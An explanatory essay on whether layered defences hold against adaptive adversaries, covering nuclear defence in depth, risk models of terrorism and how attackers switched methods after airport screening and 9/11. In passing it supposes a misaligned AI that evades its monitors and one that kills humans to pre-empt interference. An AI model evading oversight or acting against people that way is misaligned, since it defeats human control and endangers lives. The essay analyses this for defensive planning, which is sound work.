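# Whether layered defences hold against adaptive adversaries, from terrorists and hostile states to misaligned AI

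## Layered defence and the assumption that the hazard does not respond

Defence in depth uses several barriers, called layers, in sequence, so that a threat must get past all of them to do its full damage. A layer can be a wall, a vault, a checkpoint, a stockpile of vaccine or a team that watches computer logs. The appeal is that no layer has to be perfect, since the vault is still shut if a guard falls asleep.

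Engineers and governments apply layered defence to reactors, hospitals and computer networks, and some researchers apply it to catastrophes that could kill everyone on Earth. Reasoning about how much safety the layers add usually assumes that the hazard stays the same whatever the defenders do. That assumption is reasonable for a failing pump but much less so for a terrorist group, a hostile state or a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not endorse.

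### From city walls to reactors

Layered defence began in war. Around 2900 BC the Egyptian city of Hierakonpolis had two parallel, independent walls. According to Guarnieri's *Defense in depth*, these weakened and slowed attackers by forcing them to face one obstacle after another. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, similarly describe the military version as using several lines to delay an advancing opponent rather than relying entirely on one strong line.

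Nuclear engineers adopted the idea in the 1950s. The earliest trace Drouin and colleagues found is a March 1956 letter from the acting chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission to a member of Congress. The letter set out three tasks: recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, make such accidents very improbable, and protect the public through containment and isolation if one happened. A 1957 report on reactor accidents used the phrase "multiple lines of defense" for the reactor vessel and the container around it.

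When layered defence moved from fortresses to reactors, it no longer assumed an opponent. Drouin and colleagues explain the engineering version with the example of a ship that nobody is trying to stop. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to all fail than a single engine is to fail, however much effort goes into the single engine. Mixing engine types, such as nuclear steam and diesel, makes total failure less likely still.

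*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, sets out the principle in five levels. Sound design and construction prevent abnormal operation, and control and surveillance systems catch the deviations that still occur. If those fail, engineered safety features deal with the accidents that the designers foresaw, and staff have accident-management measures for severe accidents that go beyond the design. The last level is emergency response outside the plant. The first stated objective is "to compensate for potential human and component failures". The group calls the independence of the levels a key element, meaning that whatever defeats one level should leave the next one intact.

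The group knew that this is not always so. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment for coping with it. The group's remedies for fire include separate fire zones and physical distance between redundant safety systems. These hazards are the closest the engineering version comes to an adversary, but they are still very different from one, because a flood reaches two pumps in a shared basement by chance, not by searching for a common weakness. Defence in depth remains in use, and the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors.

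Security staff at nuclear sites have borrowed the idea back, with some difficulty. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that nuclear safety has broad guidance on defence in depth, while nuclear security has no comparable guidance on independent levels. The fences and doors around a site are not really independent, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder until a response force arrives. If the force does not come, they all lose most of their value at once.

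### Slices with holes

Most people who know of defence in depth know it as the Swiss cheese model. *Human error*, a paper the psychologist James Reason (2000) wrote for doctors, compares each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice covers it. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard pass through to a victim.

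Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures unintentionally build into the system, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a ward with too few nurses. They can lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure. Reason thinks latent conditions deserve the most attention because an organisation can find and repair them before anything goes wrong.

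Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, observes that the model became one of the most popular in the field and has also drawn wide criticism. The word "momentarily" matters most here, because the model has the holes line up by bad luck and soon drift apart, so each added slice makes the coincidence rarer. At Chernobyl, one of the cases Reason uses, the operators opened several holes themselves by switching off successive safety systems, though they were not trying to blow up the reactor. A saboteur would not have needed to wait for a coincidence, and an attacker can also find in advance any latent condition that the organisation could.

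### Three layers against extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies the scheme at the largest scale, to processes that could kill everyone. It describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction, because people live scattered over the planet, some have years of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild.

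They then put a number on the whole. For a given risk over a given period, say until 2100, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

where

- c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe;
- g is the probability that it gets past response and becomes a global catastrophe, given that it has already caused a catastrophe;
- e is the probability that it gets past resilience and causes extinction, given that the catastrophe is already global.

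With invented figures of c = 0.2, g = 0.1 and e = 0.05, p is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves p, but the same absolute cut lowers p more when it is made to a smaller probability. Taking 0.02 off c lowers p by a tenth, to 0.0009, while taking 0.02 off e lowers it by two fifths, to 0.0006. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times with their budget.

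The rule gives sensible advice about asteroids. If a large one causes a catastrophe, that catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and hard to reduce. Money should therefore go to detecting and deflecting asteroids, and to securing food production after an impact. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, diminishing returns favour spending on each of them, since the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. This last conclusion depends on a fairly large budget, because a small one may run out before the cheap improvements in the best layer do.

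The formula holds against any opponent because g and e are conditional probabilities, so the product is by definition the probability of getting past all three layers. The halving rule, however, assumes that the hazard does not respond, because halving c halves p only if g and e stay the same. Even for asteroids this is not quite exact, since a deflection system that works only on the smaller rocks leaves a deadlier remainder and raises e, but the remaining rocks have not changed. Now suppose that the hazard is a terrorist group with a pathogen, and that better controls on laboratory supplies cut c from 0.2 to 0.1. The group notices and spends an extra year on a strain that doctors will be slower to recognise, which raises g from 0.1 to 0.2. With e unchanged, p is back at 0.001, and the defenders have gained only a year's delay.

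### Where the framework admits adversaries

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues account for people who mean harm. They classify every risk three times, once for each layer, and three of the classes involve deliberate actors. A malicious risk starts with a small group that wants to do widespread damage. A conflict risk, such as a war, starts with large numbers of people who harm others on purpose, mostly as a means to another end. An agency risk is the danger that a deliberate actor, human or not, tries to reach every survivor.

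Cotton-Barratt and colleagues arrive at agency risk by elimination. To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe must reach everyone. It may be everywhere already, like a toxin throughout the atmosphere, or people may carry it with them, like an infection. Otherwise, it is extremely unlikely to reach the last submarine crew and the last isolated village unless somebody is looking for them. They add that such an actor may get through the resilience layer more easily because it can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. Their main suggestion for this case is measures that still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down, such as permanently staffed underground refuges, though an adaptive opponent might anticipate these too.

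Five worked examples show how the classes combine:

| Example | Origin (prevention) | Scaling (response) | Endgame (resilience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| Asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| False alarm triggers nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| Proxy war escalates to nuclear war and permanent collapse | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
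| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans to pre-empt interference | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does, while a leverage risk grows through a few enormous steps. A large risk is already global before anyone can react. In the last column, a vector is something that people carry with them. Habitat and capability risks cause human extinction indirectly, by ruining the environment or by removing an ability that society needs.

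The terrorists in the first row matter only in the first column, because once they have released the virus, the scheme treats it like any other virus. The hostile AI's aims matter only at the end, when it is hunting survivors. Its origin is classed as unseen, the class for small groups who set something off without knowing the danger. The middle column has no class for an actor who works against the response while it is under way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do list features that weaken response: a cascading risk may hinder cooperation, go unrecognised for a long time, or move too fast for anyone to act. They present these as properties that some hazards have, but an opponent could choose them.

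They also say they have not considered interactions between the layers. Their example of one defence helping or hindering another is a ban on travel during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment and so weaken resilience, or might accidentally make life harder for malicious groups. An opponent who watches one layer and changes their approach to the next would create another kind of interaction, which the halving rule does not account for. These omissions do not make the framework wrong for asteroids or for most accidents.

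### What makes an adversary adaptive

An adaptive adversary is an agent that observes defences and changes its plan to get past them. In its official risk vocabulary, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2010) similarly classes risks as adaptive if they come from people who can change their behaviour in reaction to protective measures. It classes risks from natural and technological hazards as non-adaptive, because the physical characteristics of these hazards do not change in reaction to defences. For example, tracking an asteroid does not change its orbit, and installing a second valve behind a worn one does not change how the worn valve fails.

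In a 1950 passage that appears in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener asked whether the devil the scientist fights is Manichaean, a contrary force opposed to order, or Augustinian, the mere absence of order, which is what reactor engineers mostly face.

Some hazards are hard to classify as adaptive or non-adaptive. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they are not adversaries in the sense used here because they cannot plan, for example by holding back a resistant strain until hospitals are full. DHS reserves the adaptive category for threats that humans cause intentionally. That would exclude an AI system that revised its own plans to evade its monitors, even though it would otherwise behave as the definition describes.

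Even people who know the difference between equipment failures and deliberate attacks sometimes analyse both in the same way. To explain how to calculate with layers, DHS imagines an attack that guards fail to stop with probability 0.1 and security equipment fails to stop with probability 0.3. If the two failures are independent, as DHS says they are, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. But an attacker who has studied the site may attack during a guard change, using a method the equipment cannot detect. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes more generally that the probability of an attack changes as defenders harden targets.

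How far an opponent can adapt depends on what it can observe, change and repeat, and on what resources it has. Anyone can see a fence from the road, but the size of a vaccine stockpile or the setting of an alarm may be secret. DHS lists four ways a threat can shift when it meets a deterrent: the attacker can delay, pick another target, add resources, or change the plan or method. A group that has trained for years with one weapon may have few of these options.

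The number of attempts an adversary can make is a separate factor. A suicide bomber gets one, while a thief can try every car door on a street and lose nothing when one is locked. Better-funded adversaries do not always get more attempts. A state can pay for several approaches at once, but a single failure that exposes it may bring retaliation, so in practice it may get fewer attempts than a teenage hacker.

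An opponent who has little of the four abilities can be treated, for planning purposes, much like an equipment fault, and the usual calculations for layered defences work reasonably well. Those calculations become less reliable as the abilities grow. The National Research Council observes that analyses which leave out the opponent's reactions may overstate a defence's effectiveness, because attackers can switch targets, or understate it, because some attackers will be deterred.

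The question is how much of the protection that layers give against accidents remains when the opponent can adapt, and which kinds of layer keep their value. An opponent can look for the weakest route and, when defenders block it, switch to another target, method or time, which is known as displacement. It can probe a defence, trying or watching it repeatedly to learn where it fails. It can use an insider, someone with authorised access to the defences or knowledge of them. If it is fast enough, it can finish an attack before anyone detects it and responds. It can build a single weapon whose properties defeat several layers at once. It can also attack the refuges and backups that survivors would depend on if every other layer failed.

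## Why failure probabilities mislead when an opponent chooses the route

Suppose a site has two ways in, each with three independent layers of defence. On route A the layers fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so a threat gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. Route B has weaker layers, which fail with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so a threat gets past all three with probability 0.1.

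Suppose the defences on route A fail with probability 0.002 and those on route B with probability 0.1. A random hazard that takes A 95% of the time and B otherwise gets through with probability 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0069. An opponent who knows that B is weaker will take B and get through with probability 0.1, more than fourteen times as high. Halving A's failure rate lowers the random hazard's probability to about 0.006 but leaves the opponent's at 0.1. Improving A does not help against this opponent until B is as hard to get through as A, which would require cutting B's failure rate by a factor of at least fifty.

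The 0.0069 is an average over the two routes, weighted by how often the hazard takes each one. Analysts can estimate the weights by counting past cases if the hazard has no preferences, but an opponent sets the weights itself, possibly after looking at the defences.

### Attacks as random events

Probabilistic risk assessment is the standard way to calculate averages of this kind, and engineers developed it for systems such as nuclear reactors. The analyst draws an event tree, which splits into branches at every uncertain event (a valve sticks or it doesn't), gives each branch a probability, and multiplies along each path to get the likelihood of each outcome. For terrorism, the method often comes down to one formula:

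risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

DHS completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006, using an event tree. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), dozens of experts on biological weapons estimated the probability that terrorists would select a given target, select a given pathogen, acquire it, and so on through the tree. Computer models then estimated the casualties. The assessment ranked 28 agents by risk, including 27 natural pathogens and one form of anthrax engineered to resist several drugs.

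The National Research Council's 2008 review of the assessment, requested by DHS, was harsh. One chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, objects that the assessment modelled terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. If the government bought enough vaccine to make an anthrax attack pointless, the tree's probability of an anthrax attack would stay the same, and so would its probability of whatever the group might try instead.

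Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the review committee, also argue that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities both to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using planes as the weapon. Even multiplied by the number of deaths, the product of the two would have been tiny, and the risk would have looked insignificant. This argument is weaker than the one about damage, because any fully specified plot is improbable in advance, and an event tree is supposed to add up many such plots. The error comes from spreading probability over all the plots when an attacker would concentrate on the best few.

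The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk and advised DHS not to base decisions on it until the faults were fixed. DHS updated the assessment in 2008, but according to Parnell and colleagues, the changes would not have altered the committee's verdict.

### The defence of expert judgement

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues answered the committee in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They treat every probability as a degree of belief, so an analyst can assign one to a terrorist's actions as well as to a pump's failure. Intelligence agencies already make such judgements in words, and the words can mislead. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood the odds to be much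 lower. When Kent asked the others who wrote it what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against, a disagreement that numbers would at least have exposed.

Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt. They propose estimating the probabilities given the current defences, then estimating them again when the defences change. Countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles, for example, may deter terrorists from aiming such missiles at airliners, and the new estimate should reflect that. They see no fundamental difference between this and conditioning a probability on the state of a machine. They concede that it is next to impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence and changed its plans. They also want DHS to use several kinds of model side by side, because the committee's preferred alternatives have limits too.

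Re-estimation would work in the two-route example. Once the experts realised that the opponent had compared the routes, they would replace 0.0069 with 0.1. But to do so they would have to know what the opponent knew.

### When the attacker knows more than the analyst

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) rejects the claim that the two kinds of conditioning are alike. It first considers attackers who can read the assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too unlikely to succeed, and carries out the third. The ranking is now wrong, because the two attacks it rated most likely have a probability of zero. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might simply try whatever the experts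 rate most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then prove correct, even one produced by a random number generator.

Both cases require the attacker to see the ranking, and DHS originally classified its assessment as secret. Brown and Cox's main example does not depend on a leak. An attacker has two plans and can try only one. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and both sides know this. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence against it. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 whichever plan the attacker chooses. Because the attacker wants only to succeed, a standard assessment predicts plan B with certainty and recommends spending everything on defence against B.

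Now suppose the attacker first does research that will show for certain whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker uses B. With probability 0.4 it wouldn't, and the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Defending only against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves an expected 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

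Brown and Cox also give the attack probabilities for an attacker who can research both plans and picks A if both would work. The rest of the table follows from the same arithmetic.

| What the attacker can research | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Probability that an attack succeeds | Expected lives saved by defending B only | Expected lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
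| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Plan B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Both plans | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The plans and their starting odds are the same in every row. Only the attacker's opportunities for research differ, and the defender may know nothing about them. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for this situation, which means listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Over these three rows, that defence is splitting, with a worst-case expected loss of 144,000 lives, compared with 342,000 for defending B alone.

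Their conclusion that the last row carries the lowest risk for the defender looks wrong, though. They reason that this is the only row where the attacker might learn that neither plan will work and give up. Attacks do become rarer in that row, but the avoided attacks would mostly have failed, and successful attacks are more likely than when the attacker can learn nothing (0.72 against 0.60).

Data on past attacks can mislead defenders in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, the defender's records contain only the bottom row of the table below, but the attackers also know who carried out each attack.

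| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is the easier attack for both groups. Type A has about four times the overall success rate only because the elite members nearly always chose it. The defender looks only at the totals, so strengthens the defences against A and expects any attackers who move to B to do badly. Once the attackers move to B, the success rate roughly doubles for each group.

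In a letter to the journal, quoted by Brown and Cox, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answer in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is correct, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can fail, and gives little evidence of how often it fails in practice.

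Brown and Cox draw their practical evidence from forecasting in general. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasts, where by their account experts did slightly worse than random guessing. They also quote an evaluation of a crisis warning system run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Simple models came close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision by relying largely on past values of the outcome they were predicting. A model built only on such values misses every new outbreak of conflict. These are good reasons to distrust confident attack probabilities, although predicting wars is a different task from predicting which pathogen a small group will choose.

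### Models in which the attacker decides

Instead of asking experts how likely each attack is, an analyst can calculate which attack would serve the opponent best. The National Academies committee proposed several ways to do this, including a defender-attacker-defender model with three stages. First the government commits itself to defences too large to hide, such as 100 million doses of a particular anthrax vaccine. The attacker observes them and chooses the attack with the highest expected damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever the first stage paid for, since nobody can hand out vaccine that the government never bought. The defender looks for the defence d that gives

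min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigated(d, a, m)]

where a is the attack, m is the mitigation effort, damage(d, a) is the expected damage before mitigation, and mitigated(d, a, m) is the amount that the effort takes off. The attack probabilities come out of this calculation instead of going into it.

The two-route example needs only the first two stages. Suppose the defender can halve the failure rate of one route, and the attacker then takes whichever route has the higher failure rate. That rate is max(0.001, 0.1) = 0.1 if the defender works on A and max(0.002, 0.05) = 0.05 if the defender works on B, so the defender chooses B.

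Parnell, Smith and Moxley, of the US Military Academy at West Point, built a defender-attacker-defender model for bioterrorism and compared it with standard probabilistic risk assessment. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), they found that treating the adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the risk. They would still use the standard method to assess adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the effects of an attack. This seems sensible, because chance partly determines whether a culture grows in the fermenter, even though the attacker chooses the pathogen.

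The model does not use attack probabilities, but it requires much other information. The analyst must list the attacks the opponent could carry out, set limits on its money and technology, estimate the damage for every pairing of defence and attack, and know what the opponent wants. The committee assumes that the attacker tries to maximise whatever the defender tries to minimise, and cites a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support. The attacker must also be able to see the defences, which is plausible for a national vaccine purchase but less so for a detector's settings.

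Planning for an opponent also changes how a defender should divide a budget between sites. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves this problem for both chance and a strategic opponent, assuming that each extra unit of money spent at a site has the same effect as the last. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it achieves the most, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally. When spreading money, the defender improves the worst site until it is no worse than the next, then improves both together, so the shares need not be equal. In the two-route example, the first money all goes to B.

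Attackers can also decide how hard to try. Zhuang and Bier (2007) find that more defence can lead an attacker to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of doing damage, or to make less effort, because attacking has become less worthwhile. Either response affects how much a government should spend on protection against terrorism and how much on protection against natural disasters.

### Estimating the opponent's choice

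Standard game theory requires even more knowledge of the opponent. Rios and Rios Insua point out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* that most versions assume each side knows the other's aims, beliefs and options as well as its own. Terrorists and governments both try to hide these things. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption and advises only the defender. It still treats the attacker's choice as uncertain, as a standard assessment does, but the defender estimates the probability of each choice by analysing the decision from the attacker's point of view.

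Rios and Rios Insua's example is a decision by DHS on whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights, which the terrorists will not know about when they make their own choice. DHS believes that an attempted hijacking would succeed with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are none. On a scale of 0 to 100, it values the outcomes as follows:

- no marshals and no successful hijacking: 100
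- marshals and no successful hijacking: 80, because marshals have costs
- no marshals and a successful hijacking: 10
- marshals and a successful hijacking: 0

If q is the probability that terrorists attempt a hijacking, the expected value is 80 − 8q with marshals and 100 − 72q without them. Marshals are the better choice when q is above about 0.31.

To estimate q, DHS describes the attackers it might face. The example has two classes of attacker, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Each class has a range of values for how much its members want a successful hijacking and another for how likely they think success is. DHS can draw many imaginary attackers from these ranges, work out the best choice for each, and use the share who attempt a hijacking as q.

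The attackers' choice depends on whether they expect marshals, so DHS needs a model of how the attackers think about DHS. That may require a model of how the attackers think DHS thinks about them, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where the defender has no more information to add. At that level they use a direct estimate, or a distribution that favours no option if the defender has no basis for one, and test how much the result depends on it.

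Experts still have to supply probabilities, but these now concern what attackers want, believe and can do. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied event trees, game theory and several other methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. They found that estimating attackers' decisions directly is a complex judgement, particularly because attackers adapt to the defences. Modelling the attacker's decision helped to break that judgement into parts and showed how the risk shifts when the defences change. But adversarial risk analysis does not remove Brown and Cox's problem, because no range in the model will cover a plan the defender has never thought of.

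### Less capable opponents

Critics often object that all these models assume too capable an opponent. Real groups may misjudge the odds, stay with a weapon they know, or never find out what the defences are. A defender who prepares for an ideal attacker and meets an ordinary one has wasted some effort. In Brown and Cox's example, if the attacker can't do useful research, splitting the defence saves 60,000 fewer lives than defending B alone.

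The National Academies committee calls its defender-attacker-defender model very conservative, and argues that good management means protecting against the worst possible attacks. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the attack will do less damage than the model predicts. But some of the money spent on defending against the worst attacks might have done more good against a likelier attack or a natural epidemic.

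Even an opponent with very little skill can make the random-hazard figure wrong. In the two-route example, an opponent who tosses a coin between the routes gets through with probability 0.051, more than seven times the random-hazard figure of 0.0069. That figure is right only for an opponent who picks the stronger route about 95% of the time.

Analysts can also build an attacker's limitations into their models. Adversarial risk analysis allows for attackers who reason in different ways, according to *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025). Paté-Cornell and Guikema had earlier proposed making the probability of each attack proportional to how attractive the attacker finds it. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would always choose the best option, but the proposal has some appeal as a description of a fallible attacker.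 An opponent who chose between the two routes in proportion to their chances of success would take B 98% of the time, so when the routes are this unequal, a moderately sensible opponent does almost as much damage as a perfect one.

The models can also err in the other direction, because their attackers choose only from attacks the analysts have listed, and a real group may think of another. The committee therefore also recommends red teaming, in which people immersed in the terrorists' culture and tactics play the attackers and try to win. It considers this a relatively cheap way for officials to find out what they have overlooked, although red teaming does not directly show how to divide a budget between defences.

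## How attackers switch targets and methods when one route is blocked

The models above assume that an attacker who finds one route blocked will take the next best one. The most closely studied case is the airport metal detector. Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker* reports that hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States in the five years or so up to 1972. Airports began screening every passenger on 5 January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. Economists then asked what would-be hijackers did instead.

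### Metal detectors and the attacks that replaced hijacking

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) found that hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions rose. In a barricade mission, attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. The study used quarterly counts of attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988. It applied vector autoregression with intervention analysis, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, then tests whether those numbers shift when a new policy begins.

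In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains this switching by comparing terrorist groups to businesses with scarce resources. If one kind of attack starts to take more resources, a rational group moves to a similar kind. A group that wants ransom money can hijack a plane or kidnap an executive, so the two are substitutes. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) explain in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* that other attacks are complements, which a group needs in combination, for example to keep the public anxious. Making one of these attacks harder can reduce the others too.

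In 2006, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention measures, they found that hijackings fell by an average of 6.25 per unit of time and other attacks rose by 6.8. The combined change was not statistically significant. At face value, about 1.1 other attacks replaced each hijacking, so the detectors reduced total harm only if the average replacement did less than about 92% as much harm as the average hijacking. That is hard to judge, because a hijacking endangers a whole planeload of people, but most hijackers of the period wanted to bargain, while an assassin sets out to kill. CrimeSolutions rates the measure "promising" based only on the fall in hijackings.

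The averages are also shaky. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are hardly independent, and a non-significant total could hide a real gain or loss. Public Safety Canada, summarising the same review, notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. Metal detectors were also not the only change. Landes records in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years.

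Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) re-examined the hijackings in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, using survival analysis, which models the time until the next attempt. They also found that new attempts became less likely once detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Two different methods therefore support the fall in hijackings, but there is less evidence for the rise in other attacks. The hijackers' motives also varied, and someone who wanted a free flight to another country had no reason to take up kidnapping when airport security blocked hijacking.

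The targets of transnational terrorism also shifted over several decades. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that terrorists mostly attacked officials in the late 1960s and 1970s. As governments protected their officials better, attackers turned partly to businesses, and then to private citizens when businesses bought protection too. By 1999 the running total of attacks on private citizens had passed the total for officials. Domestic groups went through the same sequence faster, apparently because they learn more quickly from one another. Better protection probably explains part of the shift, but religious groups also became more numerous and deadlier over this period, and they may have preferred civilian targets anyway.

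### September 11

By 2001, no terrorist had hijacked a US airliner anywhere in the world for 15 years. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules were supposed to produce a layered defence (9/11 Commission, 2004), but all 19 hijackers boarded their planes. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, lists seven layers. Two of them, checked baggage screening and cargo screening, had no bearing on the plot. A third, control of access to the rest of the airport, did not matter much either, because the hijackers appear to have reached the planes through ordinary passenger checkpoints. Stopping the plot therefore depended mainly on the other four layers.

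Intelligence was meant to uncover plots before attackers reached an airport. The FAA's intelligence unit depended on other agencies for information, very little of which concerned terrorists inside the United States. FAA security officials had considered the possibility of suicide hijackings since at least March 1998, but in 2000 and early 2001 they told airlines and airports that they had no indication that any group was considering them.

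Prescreening was meant to pick out dangerous passengers. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names on it, while a State Department watchlist had some 60,000, including two of the hijackers. Airlines selected nine of the 19 hijackers for extra scrutiny, either through a computer program or because of problems with their identity documents. But selection only meant that staff scanned a passenger's checked bags for explosives or kept them off the plane until the passenger had boarded, and four of the nine had checked no bags. These measures are a reasonable precaution against a bomber who wants to live, but they do nothing to stop a hijacker who intends to board.

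The metal detectors at the checkpoints were set to find guns and large knives. Three of the five hijackers who passed through Dulles airport set off alarms, and screeners checked them and let them through. The 9/11 Commission staff's best hypothesis is that a number of the hijackers carried knives with blades under four inches, which the rules allowed, so a screener who found one would have handed it back. Government inspectors had reported for years that checkpoints missed test weapons, but the staff believe the hijackers' plan did not rely on a careless screener.

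The last layer was security on board. Crews had learned from scores of earlier hijackings to meet the hijackers' demands, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. This had worked well, because longer hijackings were more likely to end peacefully. The FAA assumed that hijackers would have demands to negotiate and would not want to die. The 9/11 Commission thought that even a hardened cockpit door would have made little difference under this policy. A pilots' representative had said earlier that year that he would open any door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

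The Commission's staff concluded that the hijackers had to beat only one layer, the checkpoint. Even the checkpoint was partly working as intended, since its designers had decided not to stop short knives. Adding more layers of the same kind would have helped very little, because the designers of every layer had assumed that a bomber would stay off the plane and a hijacker would bargain. Al-Qaeda's agents took surveillance flights and used what they saw to refine the plan.

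It is less clear that September 11 was an example of displacement. Officials had worried most about bombs since the destruction of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, but al-Qaeda may have chosen hijacking for its own reasons, not because bombs had become harder to smuggle aboard.

### How four campaigns answered new defences

RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (Jackson, Chalk and colleagues, 2007) follows the same contest over many years. It covers Palestinian groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA in the United Kingdom, and sorts their responses to defensive technology into four types:

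- changing how they operated, often to hide from the defence
- changing their own technology
- moving to a place or target where the defence was absent
- attacking the defence itself

The groups often combined these. Jemaah Islamiyah, for example, responded to border controls by using false documents and taking routes where the checks were weaker. When security forces began looking for people who fitted a terrorist profile, all four groups recruited people who did not.

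Only the third type is displacement in the ordinary sense. In the others, the attacker stays on the original route and the defence there no longer works. This may be worse for the defenders, because they can go on counting that defence as a layer. RAND uses the term "window of effectiveness" for the time before attackers find a countermeasure. It can be long if a group has to work out the countermeasure for itself, and very short if another group has already done so and shares it.

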